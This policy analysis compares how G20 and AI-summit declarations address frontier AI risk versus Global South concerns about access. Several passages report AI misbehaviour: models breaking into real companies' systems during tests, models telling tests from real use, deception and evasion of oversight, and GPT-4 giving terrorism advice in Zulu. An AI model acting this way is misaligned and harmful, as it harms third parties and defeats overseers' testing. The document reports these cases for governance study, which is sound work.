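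Neville Matjie, who heads Brand South Africa, the agency that promotes the country abroad, put part of the responsibility on African governments. He told TechCabal that they had to support technology companies financially because "we can't always rely on importing technology". In his view, the declaration gives those companies something to use when they press their governments. That benefit is modest but believable for a non-binding text, provided those governments feel bound to respond.

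Research ICT Africa offered a more general defence of compromise. It compared the negotiated digital text to a camel, mocked as a horse designed by a committee but well adapted to a harsh environment. The text did not survive the ministers' meeting, which weakens the comparison. The paragraphs that did reach the leaders' declaration placed the fewest demands on other governments, and they welcomed programmes that South Africa, the African Union and UNESCO could start without waiting for the rest of the G20.

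## Did the G20 texts ever name catastrophic risk from frontier AI?

None of the four leaders' declarations from 2022 to 2025 mentions mass-casualty misuse of AI or loss of human control over it. The closest they come is "safety" and "appropriate human oversight", which appear in a list of issues that leaders drew up in New Delhi in 2023 and repeated in Rio and Johannesburg. The leaders used the word "catastrophic" in Rio, but to describe the humanitarian situation in Gaza. Yet Indonesia, India and Brazil, three of the four G20 chairs in these years, had accepted at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

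### Ten texts and seven harms

Governments have held four summits on AI outside the G20. The Bletchley summit produced the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In Seoul in May 2024, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union signed a declaration, and the next day ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains both texts. The Paris summit of February 2025 ended with the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the official text and list of endorsers from the New Delhi summit of February 2026.

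The governments at Bletchley also started a scientific review of the most capable AI systems. Its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), drew on advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. No government has to agree with the findings, so the review reflects what specialists consider dangerous rather than what states have accepted.

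In the table, a text counts as naming a harm if a passage that mentions AI describes the harm as a problem, lists it among the issues to address, or offers a remedy that could only be meant for that harm. Each cell gives the shortest wording that shows whether the text names the harm. Wording in round brackets comes close but has another plausible meaning, so it does not count. General words such as "safety" and "trustworthy" do not count either, because they could cover any harm. In the safety report, a risk counts only if it has its own section.

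| Text | Bias | Privacy | Unequal access | Disinformation | Jobs | Cyber and biological misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 leaders, Bali, 2022 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| G20 leaders, New Delhi, September 2023 | "biases" | "privacy" | "address digital divides" | – | – | – | ("human oversight") |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "bias mitigation" | "privacy" | "bridging the digital divide" | "disinformation" | ("employment") | "cybersecurity and biotechnology" | "issues of control" |
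| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | ("diversity") | "privacy" | "AI and digital divides" | – | – | – | – |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | ("diversity") | "privacy" | "AI and digital divides" | – | ("reskilled") | "chemical or biological weapons" | "evade human oversight" |
| G20 leaders, Rio, November 2024 | "biases" | "privacy" | "growing digital divides" | "disinformation" | "risks for their rights" | – | ("human oversight") |
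| Paris, February 2025 | ("linguistic diversity") | – | "reduce digital divides" | "information integrity" | "impacts of AI in the job market" | – | – |
| G20 leaders, Johannesburg, November 2025 | "biases" | "privacy" | "access to computing power" | – | – | – | ("human oversight") |
| New Delhi AI summit, February 2026 | – | – | "access to AI resources" | – | ("reskilling") | ("security aspects") | – |
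| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | – | – | ("highly uneven") | "influence and manipulation" | "labour market impacts" | "cyberattacks"; "biological and chemical risks" | "loss of control" |

Only two of the nine government texts mention misuse or loss of control. All eight that mention AI, including the Bletchley declaration, mention unequal access. That declaration, from a summit known for its focus on safety, covers six of the seven harms, more than any G20 text. The Rio text is next, with five.

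The phrase "human oversight" is the doubtful case, because it could refer either to keeping control of AI or to letting an official overturn a wrong decision about a loan or a pension. The Bletchley text suggests that governments kept the two ideas apart. It puts "appropriate human oversight" in a paragraph on AI in everyday life and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" in a separate paragraph on frontier AI. Even if "human oversight" did cover loss of control, the G20 declarations would still not mention weapons or cyberattacks as AI risks.

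The Bletchley declaration's paragraph on everyday AI seems to come from the G20. Eight weeks earlier in New Delhi, the G20 leaders had listed eleven issues, from human rights to data protection. The Bletchley declaration lists the same eleven in the same order, and it repeats the G20's call for a "pro-innovation" approach that maximises benefits and "takes into account the risks". The Bletchley governments added the paragraph on frontier AI.

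In Rio, the G20 leaders replaced New Delhi's "responsible" AI with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, a phrase that the Seoul leaders had used in May and that also appears in the title of a United Nations resolution. They did not include the Seoul text's paragraph on frontier AI.

### Who signed what

| Text | Indonesia | India | Brazil | South Africa | G20 countries signing, out of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
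| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 15 |
| Bletchley statement on safety testing, 2023 | No | No | No | No | 9 |
| Seoul leaders' declaration, 2024 | No | No | No | No | 9 |
| Seoul ministers' statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | No | 14 |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 13 |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 16 |

The last column leaves out the European Union, which joined all six, and the African Union, whose Commission signed only in Paris.

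South Africa has endorsed only one of these texts, the Paris statement, which mentions neither misuse nor loss of control. It is therefore the only one of the four chairs that has not endorsed a summit text referring to catastrophic harm. The lists do not show whether Britain invited it to Bletchley, where Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda represented Africa.

South Africa is also missing from the countries listed as nominating experts to the safety report's advisory panel, which include Brazil, India and Indonesia. The IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes the panel as drawn from countries that took part in Bletchley, which South Africa did not. But Mexico was not at Bletchley either and is on the panel, so countries could evidently join later.

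A smaller group did the work on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that ten countries and the European Union met with AI companies on the second day at Bletchley. The same eleven signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later. None of the four G20 chairs was among them, so Indonesia, India and Brazil, which had helped to name the danger, had no part in the leaders' agreements on how to respond to it.

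### Accepting the words in one forum and leaving them out in another

The Bali and New Delhi declarations came before Bletchley, so there was no agreed language on catastrophic harm for them to include. South Africa had never accepted that language when it took the chair. Of the four countries, only Brazil accepted it at Bletchley and then chaired a G20 summit whose declaration left it out. India did something similar outside the G20, with its 2026 AI summit.

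The signatures of Indonesia, India and Brazil on the Bletchley Declaration suggest that they found its claim about catastrophic harm acceptable, but not that they considered it urgent. The declaration said there was "potential for" such harm, and attached no duty to that claim for countries without frontier developers. The host had drafted the text, and refusing to join would have attracted more attention than joining.

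Omitting catastrophic risk from a G20 text is not a retraction, since leaders' declarations leave out many things that every member believes. The omission still matters in practice, because officials take their instructions partly from what leaders have agreed. A delegate who wants the digital working group to discuss dangerous capabilities cannot point to a G20 sentence that asks for it.

Other G20 members showed the same inconsistency as the chairs. The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, then all accepted a Rio declaration that did not mention frontier risk. If they considered the danger urgent, they could have pressed for a sentence on it, but they either did not try or failed.

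### From "safety" to "action" to "impact"

The AI summits outside the G20 also dropped the subject, but only after ministers at Seoul had described it more specifically than the Bletchley summit had. The ministers recognised that a model could pose "severe risks" if it helped non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons. They saw a similar danger in a model that evades human oversight by bypassing its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and changing itself without permission.

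They also planned to identify thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. One threshold might be the ability to give a beginner real help in producing a pathogen. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced this plan as the Seoul summit's main result. Ministers hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. But the Seoul summit had already made innovation and inclusivity equal priorities with safety.

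The Paris statement does not mention thresholds. Most of it concerns digital divides, market concentration, jobs and energy. Its signatories praise the two earlier summits only near the end, where they "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The statement covers only civil uses of AI, which excludes military uses but not terrorist misuse of chatbots. According to The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025), neither the United States nor Britain signed, although both had led the work on frontier risk.

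The New Delhi meeting was the fourth summit and the first in the Global South, as Nolan (2026) noted in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Its declaration does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". The nearest passage says it is important to deepen understanding of "the potential security aspects", and recommends industry-led voluntary measures and technical solutions. The companies' promises also moved away from safety. Leaders in Seoul had taken note of developers' "Frontier AI Safety Commitments", whereas companies in New Delhi made "Frontier AI Impact Commitments", which include gathering evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, according to the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

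India carried part of its G20 agenda into the 2026 summit. The summit declaration quotes the theme of India's G20 presidency, "Vasudhaiva Kutumbakam" (the world is one family), as a reason for making AI resources affordable. In 2023 the G20 had welcomed India's plan for a shared repository of digital public infrastructure. In 2026 participants took note of a charter on wider access to AI and a "Global AI Impact Commons", meant to help countries copy AI projects that have worked elsewhere. They also recognised a "Trusted AI Commons" of tools and benchmarks. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and refers early on to respect for national sovereignty and national laws.

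The New Delhi G20 declaration covered bias, privacy and human rights, and leaders also wanted to "mitigate risks". None of those three topics appears in the 2026 text from India's AI summit. The summit kept the G20's concern with access but dropped most of what the G20 had called a risk.

The change had begun before India hosted. France had already renamed the meeting an "action" summit, although India co-organised it. The 2026 declaration also had to suit a larger group of 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. The United States endorsed it after declining to sign in Paris.

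Work on catastrophic risk continued mostly among scientists. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas. They found that models were getting better at telling a test from real use, so a test could miss a dangerous ability. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons.

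India hosted the summit at which Britain planned to present this report, yet the declaration does not mention it. The report also now overlaps less with the G20's concerns. The 2025 edition covered bias and privacy, but in 2026 Bengio and colleagues restricted it to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI, leaving the broader issues to others, including a new UN scientific panel. The G20 declarations and the safety report now have only two harms in common, disinformation and effects on work, and they share those only because of the Rio declaration.

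### Three explanations for the omission

The G20 calls itself the premier forum for international economic cooperation, and its leaders wrote in New Delhi that it is "not the platform to resolve geopolitical and security issues", which plainly include terrorists with engineered pathogens. But in the same declaration they called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". In Rio, the leaders recommitted themselves to a world without nuclear weapons and supported ceasefires in Gaza and Lebanon. In Johannesburg, they included two paragraphs in their declaration on paying for pandemic preparedness, and a pandemic is one of the disasters that misuse of AI could cause.

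The G20's mandate therefore did not forbid a sentence on frontier AI. A government that disliked the subject for other reasons could still have cited the mandate, since it is easier to say that the G20 is the wrong forum than to say that you do not believe the other side. The AI summits are better evidence against the mandate as an explanation, because they had no economic mandate and the subject still disappeared from their declarations.

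G20 texts need consensus, so Argentina, Mexico, Russia or South Africa, none of which attended the Bletchley summit, could have blocked a sentence on catastrophic risk. Mexico accepted similar language in Seoul, but the other three had not accepted it anywhere by the Rio summit. China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul. A careful sherpa might have decided that the sentence was not worth arguing over.

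The need for consensus may not explain why the G20 texts don't name catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, 28 countries, including China, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States, agreed to such language, so a large group that often disagrees could accept it. Consensus could explain why a G20 proposal failed, but it is not clear that anyone made one. Brazil's negotiator did not say what the 2024 disputes over AI were about, and the 2025 disputes that Research ICT Africa recalls concerned human rights and representation.

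The chairs deliberately reframed the issue, choosing their subjects before negotiations began. Brazil started from inequality and information integrity, and South Africa's concept note started from exclusion and the extraction of data. India set the agenda twice, at the G20 in 2023 and at the AI summit in 2026, and both times access to AI took priority over its dangers. In a foreword to the safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote that for India and the Global South safety is "closely tied to inclusion", and asked for fair access to computing power and data.

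The omission may not have been deliberate. In the same foreword, Vaishnaw called safety and security "critical priorities" and pointed to the report's account of model tests, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" safety commitments. Modi had called for the testing of frontier AI in December 2023, three months after the G20 summit. India's government evidently took the danger seriously in some places but left it out of the texts whose negotiation it chaired. That could have been a strategy, but it could equally have happened because different officials worked on different files, or because the government saw frontier risk as a matter for the countries that build frontier models.

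Of the three explanations for the omission, the chairs' priorities seem the strongest, and the G20's mandate is the weakest. The chairs' choices were probably more a matter of emphasis than a plan to replace one idea of risk with another. The need for consensus may then have discouraged other members from adding catastrophic risk.

### What evidence would decide between them

The final texts cannot show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same omission, but drafts could. If a chair's first draft had a sentence on frontier AI and a later one did not, the need for consensus removed it, and the objecting government's stated reason would show whether the mandate mattered. If a delegation proposed a sentence and the chair kept it out although nobody else objected, that would be reframing. If no draft contained such a sentence and nobody asked for one, the omission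 reflected the choice of subject by the chair and every other member.

A partial drafting record exists for the 2026 AI summit. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that European officials received on 10 February, nine days before the summit adopted the text. It is almost identical to the final version, so the leaders and ministers who came to New Delhi changed very little. But the draft is marked "revised" on its cover, and the earlier version would show whether India left risk out from the start or removed it later, perhaps to win over the United States.

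A change of chair is the other test, because the priorities change while the mandate and the consensus rule stay the same. The United States presidency in 2026 offers one comparison, and the presidency of Britain, which hosted the Bletchley summit, offers another in 2027. If a G20 declaration under Britain names catastrophic risk, the mandate was never the obstacle and the chair's priorities mattered a great deal. If Britain proposes naming it and other members block it, the consensus rule will look much more important than it does now.

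## Do the two accounts of AI risk conflict?

The two accounts of AI risk conflict over some remedies, but less than their separate diplomatic meetings suggest. People who worry about exclusion and people who worry about catastrophe both ask for independent testing of AI models, reports of serious incidents and less concentration of power in a few companies. They disagree most clearly about whether very capable models should be available for anyone to download, which would make poor countries less dependent on foreign suppliers but would also let people use the models without the suppliers' safeguards.

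### Four reasons to expect a conflict

Governments have limited time and money for AI. A communications ministry in a poor country may have only two or three officials who follow the subject. If they spend a week on whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they have less time for automated loan decisions. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of African AI policy, describe the view that safety is a luxury good, which becomes a priority only after a country has met its basic needs. They find some merit in this, but answer that disinformation, surveillance and job losses are already happening in Africa, so governments cannot put them off. They add that large technology companies affect the trade-off by influencing which issues governments treat as urgent.

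Their answer works better for present harms than for catastrophic ones. For catastrophic harms, a better reply is that poor countries would not have to pay for most of the work, because the companies that train frontier models and the governments with authority over them can pay for the testing. Political attention can also grow. According to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 United Nations General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. But officials are still scarce, and a small ministry may sensibly leave frontier testing to others.

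Long lists of harms may also hide the most serious ones. "Safety" is one of eleven items in the G20's New Delhi list, and a reader cannot tell whether any of them could kill millions of people. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that general concern about AI is not enough. They want governments to appoint expert groups that study only "highly capable AI", by which they mean systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people.

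But how drafters write a list matters more than its length. The Bletchley declaration had a long list but still made misuse and loss of control clear by giving frontier AI its own paragraph, whereas the short list from the 2026 New Delhi summit left out both. A declaration by The Elders, a group of former political leaders, calls the biological, chemical and nuclear risks of military AI potentially catastrophic and also covers mass surveillance, discrimination and misinformation. The G20 list gives each item only a word or two and gives nobody a duty to act. Drafters could correct these faults without dropping any harms.

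Claims of sovereignty could also hinder inspection. If governments agreed on limits for dangerous models, outsiders would have to check developers' test results, security and use of computing power. A government that claims control over its data and infrastructure could cite that claim to refuse them. For now, this is mainly a problem with governments other than the four G20 chairs. Companies develop the most advanced models mostly in rich countries and China, so inspectors would first need the consent of the American or Chinese government.

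Sovereignty can also mean the ability to inspect AI models. *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) uses the term to cover having African experts who can assess models for risks specific to the continent, instead of relying on foreign expertise. A government that understands sovereignty this way would add inspectors, but one that understands it as keeping all data at home might obstruct them, for example by refusing to share an incident report that contains personal data.

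The most serious reason to expect a conflict is that wider access may spread dangerous abilities. *An Open Door*, from the American think tank CSIS, treats open-source AI as both a chance to narrow the digital divide and a risk to national security. Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair, made a similar point at an AI safety summit that the United Nations and Barbados held in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. He said that AI was in some ways moving "faster than the speed of safety", but that its spread needed to speed up, especially in the global South, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Microsoft sells AI, so it has an obvious interest in faster spread.

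The argument that wider access to AI spreads danger is much stronger for open models than for shared computing power. A terrorist can download an open model as easily as a clinic can, while a pool of computers shared by universities and startups is very unlikely to produce a frontier model.

### Where the two accounts meet

Testing is the best example of a need the two accounts share. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo report that users can more easily get harmful answers out of language models in languages with little training data. GPT-4, from the American company OpenAI, gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. A tester who speaks Zulu could have found both the neglect of African languages that South Africa complained of and the kind of misuse that worried the governments at Bletchley.

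But the same test will not find every harm. Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher who co-wrote the background report on disinformation for Brazil's presidency, distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceive people or help with a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how institutions use it and whom it affects. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) points out that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause harm in a country its developers never considered. One example, from a UN scientific panel on AI, is machine translation that turned the word for antibiotics into insecticides. A test for help with pathogens would miss that error. The two kinds of testing can share staff, access to models and knowledge of languages, but they need to ask different questions.

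Incident reports raise a similar difficulty. At Bridgetown the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Two weeks earlier, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), from governments and AI company leaders, had listed incident reporting among the matters needing immediate results. One reporting system could cover both an AI model that escapes a test and a welfare system that wrongly stops thousands of payments, but that depends on what counts as "serious", and governments of countries with frontier developers may want a narrow definition.

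Human oversight offers less common ground, because the two sides often mean different things by it. Provenance marking offers even less, since it may help against deepfakes but would do almost nothing to stop a home-made pathogen.

Both sides also worry about concentrated power. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit that power used to shift between countries and now moves from states to "a small number of companies and persons", allAfrica reported. South Africa's presidency had raised a similar concern about concentrated markets. Iluobe and Selvan classify both concentrated power and AI systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare as "structural" risks, which build up over a long time and which no parliament can handle alone.

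The remedies for concentrated power may still conflict with the remedies for disaster. A country that depends on two foreign suppliers wants more companies and more countries to be able to build AI. A regulator who fears a disaster may find five developers easier to supervise than fifty, and could impose tests so expensive that only the existing five can afford them. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026), a comment on a warning by the American company Anthropic, concluded that people should take the warning seriously but not use it as a pretext for entrenching American laboratories. Public funding for tests would reduce this problem, because small developers would not have to pay the same fixed costs as large ones.

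Concentration can weaken safety. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said that concentrated infrastructure also concentrates the evidence about AI's risks, Orembo reports. If only a few companies can run the largest models, everyone else learns about the dangers mostly from those companies, which have reason to play them down.

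The last argument for convergence is that no global rule will hold if most states had no part in making it. Encode Justice (2025), a youth advocacy group, thinks that including the global South would stop companies from moving to places with weaker rules and would make agreements look fair. This is only partly convincing for frontier AI, because an agreement among the few governments that oversee frontier developers would cover most of the training that matters today, whether or not Indonesia signed it. But those governments would need many more partners to deal with downloaded models, or with data centres built abroad to avoid the rules.

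More partners would also make a rule easier to enforce. French President Emmanuel Macron proposed at Bridgetown making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition for selling AI in a market. That threat becomes stronger with every large market that joins, so people focused on safety have a practical reason to care whether Brazil or India thinks the rules are fair. Broad participation is still far off. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI.

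### What researchers from the global South say

Few of these researchers dismiss catastrophic risk. An older essay by Singh and Vale in *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South* came closest. It objected to scholars presenting "existential" risks as visions of a dystopian future, and applied the term to harms in poorer countries. Orembo uses the word similarly, for harms that may seem ordinary elsewhere but can threaten someone's survival, such as credit scoring that quietly shuts informal workers out of finance or a welfare system with no right of appeal. Orembo also calls the fear of deceptive or uncontrollable models legitimate, but complains that international bodies increasingly measure that kind of danger and overlook the other.

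EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) records a seminar at the University of Cape Town that set aside "rogue algorithms, killer robots, or existential threats" to ask whose safety was at stake in Africa. During the New Delhi AI summit, Urvashi Aneja, the founder of the research group Digital Futures Lab, launched a network of researchers from the global South. According to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), she did so because organisations in these countries are putting AI into critical services quickly, often with weak institutions to catch mistakes. Two civil society coalitions took a broader political position in the Association for Progressive Communications' *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum*, asking the Geneva dialogue for a "Global South-led AI paradigm" based on human rights and ecological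 limits.

Orembo's best argument is that a company's published risk report helps in a country where journalists read it, a regulator can demand changes and a court can award damages, but may change nothing in a country without those institutions. This is also a problem for people who fear catastrophe, since many of their proposals rely on published safety plans and voluntary promises. Publishing a report that a model has dangerous abilities does little good if nobody can act on it.

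Other scholars argue that their countries would suffer most from the most capable systems. Cecil Abungu, a Kenyan legal scholar, and two colleagues wrote about the global South's role in governing catastrophic risk in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023). The 2024 paper by Abungu and colleagues describes six dangers: a harsher economy, more destructive wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation, the subordination of local cultures and mass death.

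Their economic argument starts from many poorer countries' advantage in cheap labour, which has led companies in rich countries to move telephone sales and IT support there. If AI can do this work, the companies may bring it home and automate it, and the poorer countries would lose export income as well as jobs. The argument about dictatorship is similar. A ruler who relies on soldiers and censors has to fear that some will refuse an order, but an obedient AI system would carry it out, and citizens in countries with corrupt courts would have few ways to resist.

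Five of the six dangers are familiar development problems that more capable AI would make worse, so the paper does not fully fit either account. Its claim that poorer countries are especially vulnerable is persuasive for jobs and war. The claim is weaker for human extinction, which would affect everyone alike, although the paper argues that mass deaths would be particularly unjust in countries that had gained little from the technology. The forecasts depend on how capable AI becomes and who controls it.

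G20 officials could use Abungu and colleagues' recommendation that governments form coalitions and press the leading AI companies and Western governments now, while the technology is still in development. The researchers doubt that a poor country can protect itself by regulating AI at home, because people can get around a national block on an online service, and the data centres that run it are usually abroad.

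The same person can hold both views. Chinasa Okolo, a technology policy researcher, wrote with Wiaterek and Abungu that advanced AI could cause large-scale devastation or even human extinction. Okolo and Raji (2026) recommend systemic reform, redistribution of resources and meaningful participation in AI governance for "Majority World" countries, where most of the world's people live.

Safety researchers disagree about how broad their field should be. In 2026 the International AI Safety Report left bias and privacy to others. This is more a division of labour than a rejection, and it works only if others cover those subjects. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people*, a post on an online forum for people who work on catastrophic risk, makes a similar distinction. It calls the use of AI for farming and medical diagnosis valuable but separates it from the safety of advanced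 systems, which it says will depend partly on the rules and institutions in place when those systems arrive. On that view, Africa needs a voice in frontier safety even if others handle the wider development agenda.

### What governments and the public think

Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements on AI that African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026. They also rated the national AI strategies of thirteen countries. All thirteen scored high for their emphasis on development. Only Nigeria and Morocco scored high on safety, while South Africa scored medium and six countries scored low.

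When officials did discuss safety, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. They paid little attention to frontier AI and concentrated power. Two researchers rated a small number of texts by hand, and governments may promise much more in a strategy than their ministries can do, so the scores describe what governments choose to talk about. The scores are consistent with the G20 declarations, which give more space to access to AI than to control over it.

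There may be less practical work than the strategies suggest. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) cites a finding that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

Public opinion probably encourages governments to promise benefits. Abungu and colleagues cite a 2023 survey led by Nicole Gillespie in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in rich countries did. All of these countries except China chaired the G20 between 2022 and 2025. In Brazil, trust in AI was much higher than understanding of it. The polling company Ipsos found in 2022 that people in developing countries were more optimistic about AI's effects on their lives, and the Edelman Trust Institute reported in 2024 that trust in technology was higher there.

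These surveys did not settle what people think about catastrophic risk, because someone can trust a translation app and still want the government to stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system. The surveys also predate the security incidents of 2026. Abungu and colleagues treat high trust as a weakness, because people who trust a system are easier to manipulate. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) gives another reason for the optimism, the hope in developing countries that AI will let them skip entire stages of technological development. Politicians in these countries have more to gain by promising access to AI than by warning about extinction.

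### Three cases

No government has taken a position on all three of the cases below. The table applies the reasoning of each account to them.

| Case | If exclusion is the main worry | If catastrophe is the main worry | What both could accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company wants to publish a very capable model | Publish it, with good support for local languages | Test it first, and do not publish it if it passes a danger threshold | Independent tests before release |
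| Donors offer Africa shared computing power if users pass safety tests | Access without foreign vetoes; tests for errors in local languages | Checks on users and on work with powerful models | African testers, paid for by the programme |
| AI models under test break into real companies' systems | Compensation for victims; power to cut off foreign models | Better isolation of tests; outside evaluators | Prompt reports of incidents to all affected countries |

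Suppose a company is about to release a strong open-weight model, meaning that it will publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour. The model writes good Hausa and Swahili but can also give expert help with biology and hacking.

The published weights would benefit a health ministry with a patient advice line, because the ministry could run the model itself and would no longer depend on the company. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) includes open-weight models among the ways the global South could turn claims of justice into working AI.

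The same independence makes the model hard to control. Users can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer has no record of what they ask. If the developer later discovers that the model gives effective help with a pathogen, it cannot recall the copies, whereas it could quickly fix a model that ran only on its own servers.

The two accounts lead to different recommendations only for models above some level of danger. There is little reason not to publish the weights of the much larger number of weaker models, including most of those that would improve a clinic's translations. The dispute also narrows if the ministry does not need the weights to be public. The company could license them to a regional host, such as a group of African universities, which would run the model for local users under strict security. The ministry would then be safer from price rises and sudden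 withdrawal, and its data could stay in the region. But it would depend on the host, and a thief could steal the weights if the host protected them badly.

Poorer countries have their own reason to accept a delay. Wiaterek and colleagues warn that AI security threats may do most harm to the least prepared, and a hospital with one computer technician will recover more slowly from an AI-assisted attack than a rich hospital. Agreeing on who sets the threshold is harder. If a few American companies and officials set it alone, African governments could reasonably suspect them of protecting a market.

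According to Xinhua, participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies create shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI. Donors could build such a pool for Africa and require every user to pass a safety test.

A poorly designed test would do more harm than good. A student training a small model to recognise diseased maize learns nothing from a test about weapons, and could miss a growing season while waiting for clearance. The condition would also look unfair if a startup in California could rent the same chips without any test, and people in the development camp would have good reason to object.

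The realistic danger is that someone will use the pool to remove the safeguards from a strong model that is already public. This calls for checks on who the users are and what they are working on, which are already standard on most shared university computers. The programme could then match its tests to the project. Small new models would need only registration. Anyone adapting a powerful model would have to show that its safeguards still worked, and a model for a public service would be tested in the languages of its users. Effoduh and colleagues also propose phased access to computing, which could be matched to the project in the same way.

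Africa has few people who can run such tests. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) noted that the continent still had no dedicated centre for research and policy on AI safety. Orembo wants a regional institute under the African Union, because 54 countries with very different resources cannot each build one. If the computing programme paid for such an institute, the condition would leave Africa with people who can also examine foreign models.

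The two accounts come closest to agreeing in this case. They still differ on whether a project that fails a test loses access and whether donors see the results. If donors kept a veto over both, Africa would depend on a foreign examiner instead of a foreign model.

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carried on with their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as reported in CNN's *An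 AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

People who fear catastrophe see the incidents as a mild version of what they have warned about. The models went beyond what their operators intended, and an ordinary mistake let them out. This group wants stronger isolation of tests, outside evaluators with enough access to check it, and a halt when a system crosses an agreed limit. People who worry about unequal power care most that companies with no part in the test were harmed by it. A victim in a small country might not even find out which laboratory was responsible, and that country's courts would have little power over a company with no office there.

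In Bridgetown, an interviewer asked Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, whether a frontier laboratory should have to pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the laboratory's models. Mottley said yes to both and wanted the kill switch to be a condition of sale, allAfrica reported.

The two proposals solve different problems. A switch that cuts off Barbados's access would help if a model in the country's hospitals or ministries began to misbehave. It would not have stopped the incidents of 2026, because the laboratories were running those models themselves. An agent on a foreign server can attack a Barbadian bank even if no one in Barbados is a customer of the laboratory, and only someone with access to the laboratory's computers can stop it. Compensation fits the incidents better, since it gives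 the laboratory a financial reason to isolate its tests and pays the victim, provided that a court with jurisdiction over the company enforces it.

The incidents have already brought some leaders from both sides together. In September 2026, political leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the Finnish president's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which refers to AI systems gaining unauthorised access to real systems. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents, "without widening the gap between countries" in access to AI's benefits. The signatories included William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa, although South Africa had stayed out of the earlier summit texts that referred to catastrophic harm. Brazil, India and Indonesia had accepted that language at Bletchley, but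 their leaders are not on the list of signatories as first published, which remains open to others.

The call does not mention compensation. If every country followed it, a Barbadian bank might learn sooner how an AI agent got into its systems, but it would have no new way to recover its losses.

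## Were the G20's AI commitments carried out?

Researchers at the University of Toronto gave all twenty G20 members full marks for their 2023 promise to cooperate on AI and discuss its international governance. But governments could earn those marks by joining activities that countries outside the G20 also took part in. The researchers did not score any AI promise from the 2024 Rio summit, and by late August 2026 they had published no scores for Johannesburg. Their method mostly leaves out countable results, such as the number of people trained under the AI for Africa initiative.

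### How a promise gets a score

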